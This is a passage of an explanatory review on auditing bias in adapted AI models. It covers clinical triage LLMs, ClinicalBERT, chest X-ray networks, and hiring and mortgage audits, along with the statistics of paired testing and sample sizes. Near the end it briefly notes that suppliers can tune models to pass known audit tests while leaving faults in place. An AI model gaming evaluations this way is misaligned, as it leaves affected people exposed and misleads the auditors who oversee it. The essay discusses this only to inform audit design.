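A stable model can still be inaccurate. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) had already measured how often the models disagreed with the hospital's nurses. The table shows those figures beside the audit's results for race and language, all as percentages. It omits the tenth model, which gave different answers even when the researchers repeated the same input.

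| Model | Kept its answer | Less urgent | More urgent | Disagreed with nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 95.4 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 77.2 | 6.8 | 16.0 | 45.6 |
| MedGemma-4B-IT | 87.4 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 67.6 |
| MedGemma-27B-Text | 28.3 | 27.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 59.5 | 31.3 | 9.1 | 45.5 |
| MedLLaMA2-7B | 89.5 | 0.6 | 9.9 | 82.9 |
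| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.3 | 20.9 | 36.8 | 56.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.2 | 21.3 | 31.5 | 52.6 |

MedLLaMA2 was the second most stable model, but it disagreed with the nurses in more than four cases out of five, nearly always by rating the child as more urgent than they had. When a model rates almost everyone as urgent, its ratings have little room to change in response to anything else. The nurses' ratings are also an imperfect standard, since physicians who reviewed 100 of the cases agreed with the nurses on only 74.

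Fine-tuned Qwen was more stable and more accurate than the original model, and it still reacted to added text. When the researchers added a clinical finding that should raise the urgency, it responded more often than the original did. With severe pain added, the share of cases moved to a more urgent level rose from 63.9 to 89.8 per cent.

### How much of the change concerns bias

Much of the original 16 per cent was not a difference between groups. A model that reacts to any added text, whatever it mentions, will score badly. Adding "White" changed the original Qwen's answer in 15.9 per cent of cases, and adding "Non-Hispanic Black" changed it in 19.0 per cent. To see whether the model treats the groups differently, one can calculate a net shift for each phrase and compare opposing phrases:

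net shift = undertriage rate − overtriage rate

The table gives this figure in percentage points, calculated from the audit's results. A positive number means that, on balance, the phrase made children seem less urgent.

| Added phrase | Original Qwen | Fine-tuned Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| White | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Non-Hispanic Black | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| Speaks English | +9.4 | +2.8 |
| Needs an interpreter | −8.2 | +2.0 |
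| Commercial insurance | +17.0 | +6.8 |
| No insurance | +9.4 | +2.3 |
| Stable housing | +17.6 | +2.3 |
| Unstable housing or homeless | −13.1 | −1.4 |

The original model had almost no net difference between Black and white children, so fine-tuning had little to remove. Its large differences for language and housing nearly vanished after fine-tuning, while the insurance gap shrank less, from 7.7 points to 4.5. For language, housing and insurance, the original model rated the disadvantaged child as more urgent, which Aljohani and colleagues describe as a conservative shift.

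One reaction got worse after fine-tuning. When the phrase described a busy night or weekend, the undertriage rate rose from 7.1 to 10.5 per cent. A crowded department is no reason to rate a child as less ill, and the added training seems to have strengthened this mistake.

The improvement is surprising because the adaptation data probably mentioned social details only rarely, and according to the linear argument for persistence, training cannot correct a feature that never appears. The hospital's dataset had fields for age, symptoms, vital signs and medical history, but the researchers list none for race, language or insurance. Qwen itself wrote most of the training case descriptions from these records. Training on more than 100,000 cases may have taught the model to rely so heavily on clinical findings that other details matter less.

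The phrases may also still shift the fine-tuned model's scores but change fewer answers because its top answer has a wider lead. If the original model scores level 3 above level 4 by 0.3, a phrase that moves the scores by 0.5 towards level 4 changes the answer. If fine-tuning widens the lead to 1.5, the same phrase no longer changes that answer, although it will still do so when the scores are closer. Wider leads cannot be the whole explanation, because they would also have made the model's answers less responsive to clinical findings. The scores for all five levels would show how much each phrase still affects the model.

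### Whether the comparison is fair

Aljohani and colleagues may not have obtained answers from the two versions of Qwen in the same way. For the fine-tuned version, they compared the model's scores for the five permitted labels and took the highest. They do not state whether they did the same for the original version or let it write an answer. A written answer can include stray text that software must interpret, and some apparent changes in the answers could come from that step.

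This probably matters little. Both versions gave identical answers in five repeated runs. In the earlier triage paper, the original model took 0.32 seconds per case, compared with 27 seconds for the larger Qwen model, so it was not writing long answers. Still, rerunning the original model with the label-scoring method would take little compute and remove the doubt.

In a further test on 245 cases from the triage handbook, fine-tuned Qwen kept its answer about 96 per cent of the time. This result adds less than it appears to because the model's training data also included 245 handbook cases, apparently the same ones, though the researchers call the test cases external.

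Even a perfect before-and-after comparison shows only what fine-tuning changed. To find out how much of the remaining bias came from Qwen, the team would need to fine-tune a second pretrained model on the same data and audit it in the same way. Aljohani and colleagues already did the fine-tuning in the earlier paper, where they also adapted Qwen2.5-14B, BERT and ClinicalBERT to triage. These models disagreed with the nurses in 25.9, 29.3 and 30.4 per cent of cases respectively, but the audit did not include them.

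### Other medical models and their general counterparts

MedGemma-27B-Text did worst in the audit. It kept its answer in 28.3 per cent of the race and language tests on hospital cases and 25.4 per cent of those on handbook cases, and its rating moved by at least two levels in more than half of the tests. However, the audit's overall table appears to give this model a rate of change of only 17.3 per cent, which cannot be right for the same set of tests because the race, language and socioeconomic phrases alone would produce at least 27 per cent.

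Whatever the correct figure, it does not show that medical training increased the model's bias, because the audit did not test the general models that developers adapted into MedGemma and MedLLaMA2. Those models might have been just as unstable. The results do show that a buyer cannot assume medical training makes a model safer.

In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to predict death and length of stay from 1,001 intensive-care admission notes, then changed one detail in the notes at a time. The eight included one matched pair, the general model Phi4-14B and its medical version, Meditron3-Phi4-14B. Phi4 was one of the two models that reacted most to race and gender, but its medical version was not, which fits the Qwen result.

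Their figures also confirm that counting changed answers can mislead. When details were altered in short notes containing only basic patient information and vital signs, Phi4's probabilities for the patient's length of stay changed by an average of 0.62, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The medical version's probabilities changed by only 0.13, yet its share of changed answers was slightly higher, at 38.1 per cent compared with 36.9. Most of the altered details were vital signs, to which a model ought to react, so these numbers measure general sensitivity rather than bias.

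*CLIMB* (2024) found the opposite in two other pairs. It measured how strongly models associate diagnoses with particular groups, and found more bias in BioMistral and OpenBioLLM than in the general models they were built from. But Meditron 7B, another medical model, was among the least biased models tested. These results concern intrinsic bias rather than clinical decisions, so they do not directly contradict the triage audit.

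Averages over many models are weaker evidence of what medical training does, because the models differ in many other ways. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, Mardian and Liu (2026) gave models medical exam questions with an added instruction to consider equity. In 33 per cent of responses, the models brought up race, income or sex when the question had not mentioned it. For nine medical models the rate was 19 per cent, lower than for any other class. Mardian and Liu think the rate depends on how well a model follows instructions, so the medical models may just have followed the added instruction less closely.

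### A clinical model and its training text

Another approach is to compare a model's associations with the clinical text that trained it. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, did this in June 2026. ClinicalBERT is BERT after further pretraining on notes from MIMIC-III, a database of patients at a Boston hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted a description such as "black male" and blanked out a target word, as in "The black male patient [blank] not to unwrap". The model then gave the probability of "requested" in the blank. The bias is the difference from the same sentence about a white man:

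model difference = P(word | group) − P(word | white male)

Soetan also counted how often each word appears in notes about patients of each race. A result contradicts the corpus if, for example, the model gives a word a lower probability for Black patients even though the word is more common in their notes. "Refused" appears 15.4 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 7.8 times in notes about white patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women. Of 32 findings, 21 (65.6 per cent) contradicted the corpus, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients.

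Taken at face value, this suggests that the clinical notes were not the source of the bias, because a model that had only learned their word frequencies would be biased in the same direction as the notes. Soetan concludes that the model generated most of the bias itself instead of inheriting it from the data.

The figures behind the percentage are weak, though. Soetan describes 32 statistically significant findings, but the tables list only 17. Of those, 16 can be compared with the corpus and 13 contradict it, which would make the percentage higher. But the correction for multiple testing seems to cover only the 17 results that were already significant. If it covered all the words and groups in the study, up to 119 tests, as few as three results would remain significant. All three concern "requested" and "agreed", to which the model assigned lower probabilities for Black patients.

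The word counts look worse because they seem to come from samples of only a few thousand words. Every published rate for Hispanic patients is a whole multiple of 1 in 2,400, and every rate for Asian patients is a whole multiple of 1 in 2,100. The word "agitated" seems to occur only six times for Black patients, once for Hispanic patients and never for Asian patients. With counts this small, one more or one fewer occurrence can decide whether a finding counts as a contradiction. The paper's appendix also gives different rates for "compliance", with the order of Black and white patients reversed.

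Soetan sorted the notes by the race in each patient's hospital record, but ClinicalBERT saw only the text. A larger sample would not fix this mismatch. If a note about a Black patient never mentions race, the model cannot learn from it to connect "refused" with the word "black". The relevant frequency is how often the two words occur together, as in the measure Yahia and colleagues used for stereotypes.

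A contradiction with the clinical notes also would not prove that the bias came from BERT, because Soetan did not test BERT before its clinical training. The bias might come from the original BERT, from the way clinical training changed the network, or from the unnatural wording of the test sentences, since doctors rarely write "the black male patient requested". Running the same 98 sentences through the original BERT would narrow this down. If the original BERT already assigned "requested" a lower probability for Black men, it would be a plausible source of the bias, and training a different general model on the same notes would test whether it was.

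### Gender and race inside a model

If general associations affect medical answers, it should be possible to find the parts of the network that carry them. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) looked for these parts in OLMo-7B-Instruct, a general assistant given clinical tasks. When asked to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, the model made 94 per cent of them women, compared with about 76 per cent of real patients in the United States. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the figures were 98 and 64 per cent.

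They used activation patching, as Yahia and colleagues did for stereotypes. They took the activation for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted it where the model was reading the name of the disease. For each layer, they calculated how much of the possible increase in the probability of "Male" this produced:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) ÷ (1 − p before)

If the probability of "Male" rose from 0.06 to 0.53, the score would be 0.5. The effect was concentrated in one middle layer, the eighteenth. Inserting the activation there at normal strength did not change the patients' gender, but at double strength or more, every invented patient was a man. Race was spread across several layers and words, and changing a single layer had less effect.

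Ahsan and colleagues then applied the method to 1,000 real hospital summaries of women with anxiety, after removing the words that revealed gender. They asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. It answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with the "female" activation than with the "male" one, and 8.25 points more often with "Black" than with "white". Stating the group in the prompt instead gave a similar difference for gender (3.6 points) but a smaller one for race (4.3 points). The results varied a lot between four wordings of the question, with a spread of 5.8 points for race.

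The researchers took an activation from the word "prostate" in a medical prompt and inserted it into OLMo's processing of ordinary sentences about nurses, secretaries and teachers. In 25 of 26 sentences, OLMo switched from female to male pronouns. It therefore uses much the same internal feature for gender in medicine as elsewhere, so general stereotypes could influence its clinical answers. The experiment doesn't show that this happens in a model with clinical training, because OLMo had none. It also doesn't show whether OLMo's association of depression with women came from stereotypes or from medical statistics in its training text, since doctors do diagnose depression more often in women.

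### X-ray and CT models

In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment comparing networks pretrained on ImageNet's everyday photographs with networks pretrained on RadImageNet, a collection of medical scans. They fine-tuned both on the same small sets of X-rays or CT scans, after adding a shortcut to each set. In one set, for instance, they selected the X-rays so that women were more likely to have atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. They varied the strength of this link, then tested the networks on images where it was reversed.

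The ImageNet and RadImageNet networks did about equally well on ordinary test images, but the ImageNet networks usually did worse when the shortcut was reversed. When the shortcut was gender, their AUC was 0.12 lower on average, a statistically significant difference. The gap was wider for some artificial shortcuts. In one CT experiment, the researchers smoothed the images that showed a lung mass. As the link between smoothing and masses grew stronger, the AUC on reversed images fell from 0.83 to 0.60 with RadImageNet pretraining, but from 0.70 to 0.01 with ImageNet. An AUC of 0.01 means the network rated the healthy scan as more suspicious in nearly every pairing of a healthy scan with a diseased one.

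The adaptation data created this bias, but the pretrained model determined how strongly the network learned it. Part of the bias is therefore inherited under the causal definition, even though nobody has shown that ImageNet links women with lung disease. Steed and colleagues found that pretraining hardly affected disparities in occupation prediction, a task closer to hiring.

On CT scans, networks trained from scratch relied on the shortcuts about as much as the ImageNet networks did, so the benefit came from medical pretraining rather than from avoiding ImageNet. But RadImageNet contains no X-rays, and when the shortcut was a slight graininess in X-ray images, both the RadImageNet and ImageNet networks relied on it heavily. The RadImageNet networks also trained for about twice as long on average, so the two groups differed in more than their starting point.

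Further training does not have a consistent effect on fairness. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) found that fine-tuning made one model, GLoRIA, fairer by age and gender but the others less fair.

Developers might hope to predict such differences from the patient information in a model's features. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, using Rad-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays. They froze the network and trained three kinds of add-on to recognise eight findings, then trained probing classifiers to predict the patient's race from the resulting features. With the simplest add-on, the AUC for race was about 0.88 to 0.89. A small extra network lowered it to between 0.77 and 0.83, though it was trained only on the eight findings.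 An add-on that combined several layers raised it to about 0.94 and was also the most accurate at diagnosis.

None of this predicted which groups the models served worse. When Gupta, Stanley and colleagues changed which layers the last add-on used, the early layers revealed the least about race but produced the largest differences in diagnostic performance between groups. For some findings, such as fluid around the lungs, the differences stayed much the same whichever add-on the researchers used. Finding out whether patients get unequal results therefore requires comparing the model's diagnoses between groups for each disease, because a probe can only show that the model has information about race.

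## The view that testing outputs is enough

A bias harms a patient, job applicant or borrower only if it changes what the model gives them, and that change is directly visible in the outputs. Cen and Alur base their case for black-box auditing largely on this point in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*. An auditor who sends inputs to the finished model and records the answers is testing the system that people face. They compare this to crash-testing a car, which shows how the whole car performs without anyone inspecting its parts.

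Cen and Alur argue that neither the training data nor a description of the training procedure can replace such a test. Developers who train on the same data can end up with very different models, depending on their settings, the network's design and chance. For example, the small Pythia models that Yahia and colleagues compared differed only in random seed but had very different scores for stereotypes about appearance. Carefully cleaned data can still produce a biased model.

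Black-box testing also lets the supplier keep its weights and data private. The same test works on any kind of model, so a recruitment firm that replaces the pretrained model behind its hiring tool can run last year's test on the new version. Testing is also cheap. To test human recruiters in the same way, an auditor would have to bring them all together, give them applications to assess and rely on them to behave as usual.

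Cen and Alur also describe how to turn a legal rule into a statistical test. Suppose the law allows approval rates to differ between two groups by at most η. The auditor then calculates

g = |approval rate of group 1 − approval rate of group 2| − η

and the model complies if g is zero or less. Because the auditor sees only a sample of decisions, the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. If the limit is 5 percentage points and the auditor measures a gap of 4, give or take 3, the true gap could be on either side of the limit. The model passes if the law presumes compliance, and fails if the supplier has to prove compliance.

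They accept that testing outputs is not enough for every purpose, since black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show how to repair a model. They recommend adding limited access to other information where an inspector needs it.

### Paired tests

The basic method is the paired test, in which the auditor changes only a sign of group membership and counts the decisions that change in each direction. The sign can be an explicit label, such as the phrases about race in the triage audit. Labels are easy to interpret, but real documents often reveal group membership less directly. Names are more realistic, though they also suggest education, income and citizenship. Auditors therefore use many names for each group, so that the result does not depend on a few unusual ones. To test dialect, the auditor writes the same content in two dialects, such as African American English and standard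 American English. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which African American English led models to suggest less prestigious jobs. Dialect pairs are harder to construct because a rewritten sentence may also differ in formality or meaning.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models with names from earlier field experiments on human employers. Each model was given 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings and answered only "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. In 953 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted the candidate with a distinctively white name and rejected the otherwise identical candidate with a distinctively Black name. The reverse happened in 443 pairs, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12 per cent of the total.

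None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in post-training caused it. But they tested only one model from 2023, and they did not compare any model before and after post-training.

### A large audit of mortgage decisions

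*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, November 2026) reports an audit that includes an adapted model. The audit used real applications from 2023 that American lenders had denied, all from neighbourhoods where at least half the residents were Black, at least half were Hispanic or at least 30 per cent were Asian. It matched each neighbourhood with a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area, with an average income within 10 per cent of its own.

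Each model received two versions of each application, one with the original neighbourhood's income level and minority share and one with those of the white neighbourhood. The applicant's income, debts and loan were the same in both, and neither version stated the applicant's race. With 8,373 pairs, four models and four sets of instructions, the audit covered 267,936 decisions. The table shows the results for 15 combinations of state and minority group when the instructions didn't mention fairness.

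| Model | Average gap in denial rate (percentage points) | Combinations with a significant gap | Example (minority version, white version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 15 | Hispanic, New York: 54.7%, 34.0% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 13 | Hispanic, New York: 50.4%, 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 11 | Black, New York: 68.7%, 62.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 2 | Black, Illinois: 49.8%, 47.5% |

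Mistral seems almost unbiased by this measure. But the models also had to choose from nine standard reasons for each denial, and Mistral's reasons differed between the two versions. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave the vague reason "Other", which an applicant cannot correct or dispute, for 51.3 per cent of the minority versions and 7.7 per cent of the white ones. An auditor who checked only the decisions would have missed this difference.

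Instructions to be fair had mixed effects. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but raised Qwen's from 4.1 to 4.6. Telling them instead to act as a fair-lending examiner raised Llama's gap to 14.1.

The design has some weaknesses. The two neighbourhoods could differ slightly in income, which might explain part of the gap. The applications contained no credit scores, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would with a complete file. Agarwal and colleagues used a chat format that Llama, Mistral and Qwen were not trained on. The study included only applications that lenders had denied, so its figures do not estimate the gap among all applicants.

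The finance model is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for finance and business. It had a smaller gap in decisions than the general Llama assistant, but it cited insufficient cash significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in eight of the 15 combinations, while the general assistant did so in none. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that financial training may have strengthened this association. That is plausible, but they don't report whether the finance model started from the same assistant or from the raw pretrained model. Separating inherited bias from added bias would also require repeating the financial training on a different pretrained model.

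### Scoring open-ended answers

Many adapted models write summaries or advice instead of choosing between "approve" and "deny". To test these models, the auditor collects several answers to each version of a prompt, turns each answer into a number and compares the averages. The number might be a salary the model suggests, a count of certain words, or a rating by a person or another language model.

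Keita and colleagues tried several of these measures on the same candidates. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made 12 versions of each, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five language models, acting as either a recruiter or a senior personnel expert, estimated a salary, recommended ten jobs and wrote a short assessment. The average salary estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

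The researchers scored the written assessments with dictionaries of words associated with warmth, such as kindness, and agency, such as decisiveness. The models used more warm adjectives and fewer agentic ones for women. But the résumés described women with words like "understanding" and men with words like "technical", so the models may have repeated that wording. When the men's and women's résumés had the same descriptions and differed only in name, title and pronouns, the assessments rarely differed significantly. Salary estimates were still higher for men in three of four models acting as recruiters, and in one of four acting as senior experts.

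Random variation is a particular problem with open-ended answers. The five jobs GPT-4o-mini ranked highest for the white man and for the white woman had an average overlap of 0.372, where 1 means identical lists. Two lists for the same résumé would also differ, so the right baseline is the overlap between repeated answers to one version. Keita and colleagues included a small test of this kind.

Some interfaces return the probability of each possible answer, which removes the need for repeated sampling. Suppose a model says "yes" to two versions of a case with probabilities 0.40 and 0.50. An auditor who sees only answers would need to run each version about 390 times to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With probabilities, one request per version is enough. This works best when the model gives a short answer immediately. If it first writes out its reasoning, the probability of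 "yes" depends on what it happened to write, so the auditor still needs repeated samples.

Gao et al. and Agarwal et al. avoided most random variation by having the models always choose the most probable next token. This makes results repeatable, but it can hide a bias. If a name lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55, the model still answers "yes" both times. With the model's usual randomness, applicants with that name would get "yes" much less often. An audit therefore tests the system people face only if it uses the same settings.

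### How many cases an audit needs

Auditors often want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap (80 per cent "power") and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one that does not exist. If they compare unrelated applicants from two groups with approval rates p and q, they need approximately

cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With approval rates of 60 and 55 per cent, the required sample is about 1,530 cases per group, or 3,060 in total.

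A paired test usually needs far fewer because each applicant serves as their own comparison. Let b be the share of pairs that change in one direction and c the share that change in the other. Then

pairs = [1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² ÷ (b − c)²

If the decision changes against the group in 7 per cent of pairs and in its favour in 2 per cent, the approval rates again differ by 5 points, but about 280 pairs are enough, which takes 560 requests instead of 3,060.

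Random variation reduces this advantage. Suppose it causes another 5 per cent of pairs to change in each direction, giving 12 and 7 per cent. The gap is still 5 points, but detecting it now takes about 590 pairs. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. Gaps below one percentage point, such as several that Gao and colleagues reported, usually take thousands of pairs to detect.

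After the test, the auditor can use McNemar's statistic to check whether chance could explain the imbalance. Here b and c are numbers of pairs instead of shares:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. For GPT-3.5-turbo, with 953 and 443 changed pairs, it is about 186.

These formulas assume the cases are independent. Gao and colleagues used four pairs of candidates for each job posting, and a model's answers about the same posting are likely to be similar. They therefore recalculated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole postings instead of single pairs, and their main conclusions did not change.

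### Many comparisons and early stopping

An auditor who tests enough models or groups will find some apparent bias by chance. With 14 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.36 per cent here. Of the nine models that seemed to favour Black names, two, Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, had results that were not significant at that threshold.

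Bonferroni is strict and can miss real effects. Agarwal and colleagues instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. For 15 tests, the auditor ranks the p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no bias) from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k ÷ 15, and reports every result up to that rank. The researchers applied this separately to well over a hundred groups of 15 tests, so a few of their findings are probably false, but chance could not explain significant gaps for Llama in all 15 combinations.

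Checking the results while the audit is still running causes a similar problem. An auditor who looks five times, at evenly spaced points, and stops at the first result below 5 per cent has about a 14 per cent chance of a false alarm. One solution is to require much stronger evidence early on. When the auditor has used a share t of the planned cases, the O'Brien–Fleming rule sets the threshold at

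threshold = 2 × [1 − Φ(1.96 ÷ √t)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.00009 after a quarter of the cases, 0.006 after half and 0.05 at the end.

The auditor can also use a test that stays valid whenever they stop. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes such tests as a form of betting. An auditor might start with £1 and, before seeing each changed pair, bet half of what they have that the change will go against a particular group. A correct bet increases their money by half, and a wrong one halves it. If changes are equally likely in both directions, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore stop and report bias on reaching £20, with at most that risk of a false alarm. If 7 per cent of pairs changed against the group and 2 per cent in its favour, this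 would typically take about 19 changed pairs, or 210 pairs in total, though some audits would take much longer.

### Searching for biases nobody named

A paired test measures only the effect of the feature the auditor changes. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, discuss lenders who left race out of their decisions but used postcodes, which in a segregated city reveal much the same information. Changing the race field would have no effect on those decisions. Their method instead adjusts all the other fields, as little as possible, until nobody could predict race from them, then measures how much less accurate the model becomes. The method was designed for tables of data, and removing every trace of race from a free-text résumé is harder.

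Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for language models. Their system works as follows:

1. It sorts the test cases into groups of similar ones and shows 30 typical cases to a language model, which suggests features that might affect decisions.
2. For each feature, a language model writes one version of a case that emphasises the feature and one that removes it.
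3. The system gives both versions to the model under test and applies McNemar's statistic, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of features.
4. It adds more cases in stages, and stops testing a feature early if the evidence is already strong or if a significant result has become very unlikely.

Early stopping cut the number of requests by about a third. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The system found known biases and some that earlier audits had not covered, such as sensitivity to formal writing. In hiring, QwQ-32B accepted candidates 4 percentage points more often when their résumés emphasised Spanish. All the significant effects of race and gender in hiring favoured Black candidates or women, by 2.7 to 5.1 points, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for most newer models.

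The researchers wanted to find biases that are missing from a model's stated reasons, so the system drops a feature if the model cites it as a reason in more than 30 per cent of the changed decisions. A general audit should leave out this step, because a model that rejects people for their religion is biased even if it cites religion as the reason. The system also tests only features that a language model generated after reading 30 cases, so it could miss a bias that affects a small or unusual group.

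### When test cases differ from real users

Even a large audit can give the wrong answer if its cases do not resemble the people who use the system. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, prove this with a simple example. They measure the difference between two populations by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two populations give to any event:

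α = largest value of |D(F) − D′(F)|

Here D is the real population, D′ is the auditor's set of cases and F is any group of cases, such as "women under 30 with no savings". By the theorem, the measured disparity is wrong by exactly α for some models and populations.

The proof uses abstract variables, but a lender's model can illustrate it. Half the applicants are men and half are women. The model approves half of each group, except among the self-employed, where it approves all of the men and none of the women. Suppose no real applicants are self-employed, but 10 per cent of the auditor's cases are. The two populations then differ by α = 0.10. The auditor finds that the model approves 55 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, a 10-point gap that does not exist among real applicants. If instead 10 per cent of real applicants are self-employed and none of the auditor's cases are, the auditor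 misses a real gap of the same size.

The theorem shows that an error of α is possible, but the error can be larger. Suppose a minority group makes up 10 per cent of applicants and half its members have short credit histories. The model rejects that half and approves everyone else. If the auditor's cases are the same except that everyone has a long credit history, the two populations differ by only α = 0.05. The auditor finds no disparity, although the real approval rates are 100 per cent for the majority and 50 per cent for the minority. The error is ten times α because a small change in the whole population can be a large change within a small group.

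In an example with real data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained a model on census records from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then measured its gender gap using data on people from other states. The true gap was 0.01, but the estimates were wrong by about 0.13 on average. With data from any of six states, including Utah and Wyoming, an auditor would have wrongly concluded that the gap exceeded a limit of 0.2.

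Their solution is for the supplier to run the model on its own users' data and release an artificial or deliberately noisy dataset that preserves the relationship between group and decision. In their experiments, this was generally more accurate than black-box testing. But the black-box auditor chose each attribute at random, which would produce many implausible profiles, and a real auditor could do better by using public statistics. The solution also means trusting the supplier to prepare the evidence, which gives up one of the main advantages of testing the model directly.

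### Choosing the next question

Auditors can save requests by using earlier answers to choose later questions. One approach is to learn a copy of the model and measure the copy's bias. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2025), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, show why this is risky:

error in the disparity ≤ (share of cases where the copy is wrong) ÷ (share of people in the smaller group)

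If the copy is wrong in 3 per cent of cases and the smaller group makes up 5 per cent of the population, the measured disparity could be wrong by up to 60 percentage points. An accurate copy also lets the auditor, or anyone who obtains it, reproduce the supplier's product.

In September 2026, Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, proposed learning only how the model's decisions differ between groups. The auditor begins with a set of candidate rules, called "bias probes", that predict these differences, and a pool of cases from the real population. The auditor then repeats these steps:

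1. Draw one case from each group, such as one man and one woman.
2. If all the remaining rules predict the same difference between the model's decisions on these cases, skip them.
3. Otherwise, ask for the difference. It is 1 if the model approves only the man, −1 if it approves only the woman and 0 if it treats them alike.
4. Discard every rule that predicted the wrong difference.

With probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that survives this process is wrong for at most a share ε of such pairs. Each difference can be wrong by at most 2, so the estimated disparity is wrong by at most 2ε. The number of pairs to draw is proportional to

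n = (d + ln(4 ÷ δ)) ÷ ε

and, apart from a constant factor, the number of questions is at most

1.7 × s × ln(2.7n ÷ s) + ln(2 ÷ δ) + 1

Here d measures how varied the candidate rules are. The "star number" s is the largest number of separate places where a bias could go undetected. More exactly, it is the size of the largest set of questions for which each question has a candidate rule that differs from a shared reference rule on that question and no other in the set. If d is 10, s is 20, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, then n is about 1,440 and the second formula gives about 190, so the auditor would skip most of the pairs.

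Ajarra and Basu also prove that in many cases no method can do much better. When δ is small, any auditor needs a number of questions at least proportional to the larger of d and min(s, 1 ÷ ε). They state that the rules are learnable only if s is finite, but this conflicts with their own upper limit, under which the auditor can finish in about n questions even when s is infinite.

They tested the method on three small datasets about criminal reoffending, credit and students, using linear models, random forests and small neural networks. After 1,000 questions, its estimates were generally more accurate than those of simpler methods. The method also showed where disparities were largest. In the reoffending data, for instance, the racial gap was greater among people with several earlier arrests.

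This approach is not yet practical for language models. The auditor must specify the candidate rules in advance, and nobody has a manageable list of the ways a language model might treat two free-text résumés. The pool of cases must also represent the real population, so the method does not solve the problem that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe.

### What a clean result covers

If an auditor tests 280 pairs and no decision changes, the decision could still change in up to about 1.1 per cent of similar pairs (with 95 per cent confidence). For a system that handles a million applications a year, that could affect as many as 11,000 people.

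The result also applies only to the task and kind of input the auditor tried. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the strongest preference for Black names of any model in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, but the largest gap against minority neighbourhoods in the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues. A bank that relied on the hiring result would have expected the opposite of what the mortgage audit found. A supplier who knows which tests an auditor will use can also tune a model to pass them.

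## The view that inspectors need internals or development records

Researchers who want deeper access for inspectors accept that the harm appears in the outputs, but they object that an inspector can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues argue that output tests therefore tend to miss rare failures. Tuning a model to pass known tests can also leave the underlying fault in place.

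A system can pass a simple test of equal treatment and still base its decisions on group membership. Suppose a hiring model marks women down for engineering posts and marks men down by the same amount for nursing posts. If the auditor's test set has equal numbers of both posts, men and women will have the same acceptance rate. A paired test, which changes only the applicant's gender, will also show equal numbers of decisions changed in each direction. Splitting the results by post would expose the bias, but the auditor has to think of doing so. The example therefore counts against crude output tests more than against output tests in general.

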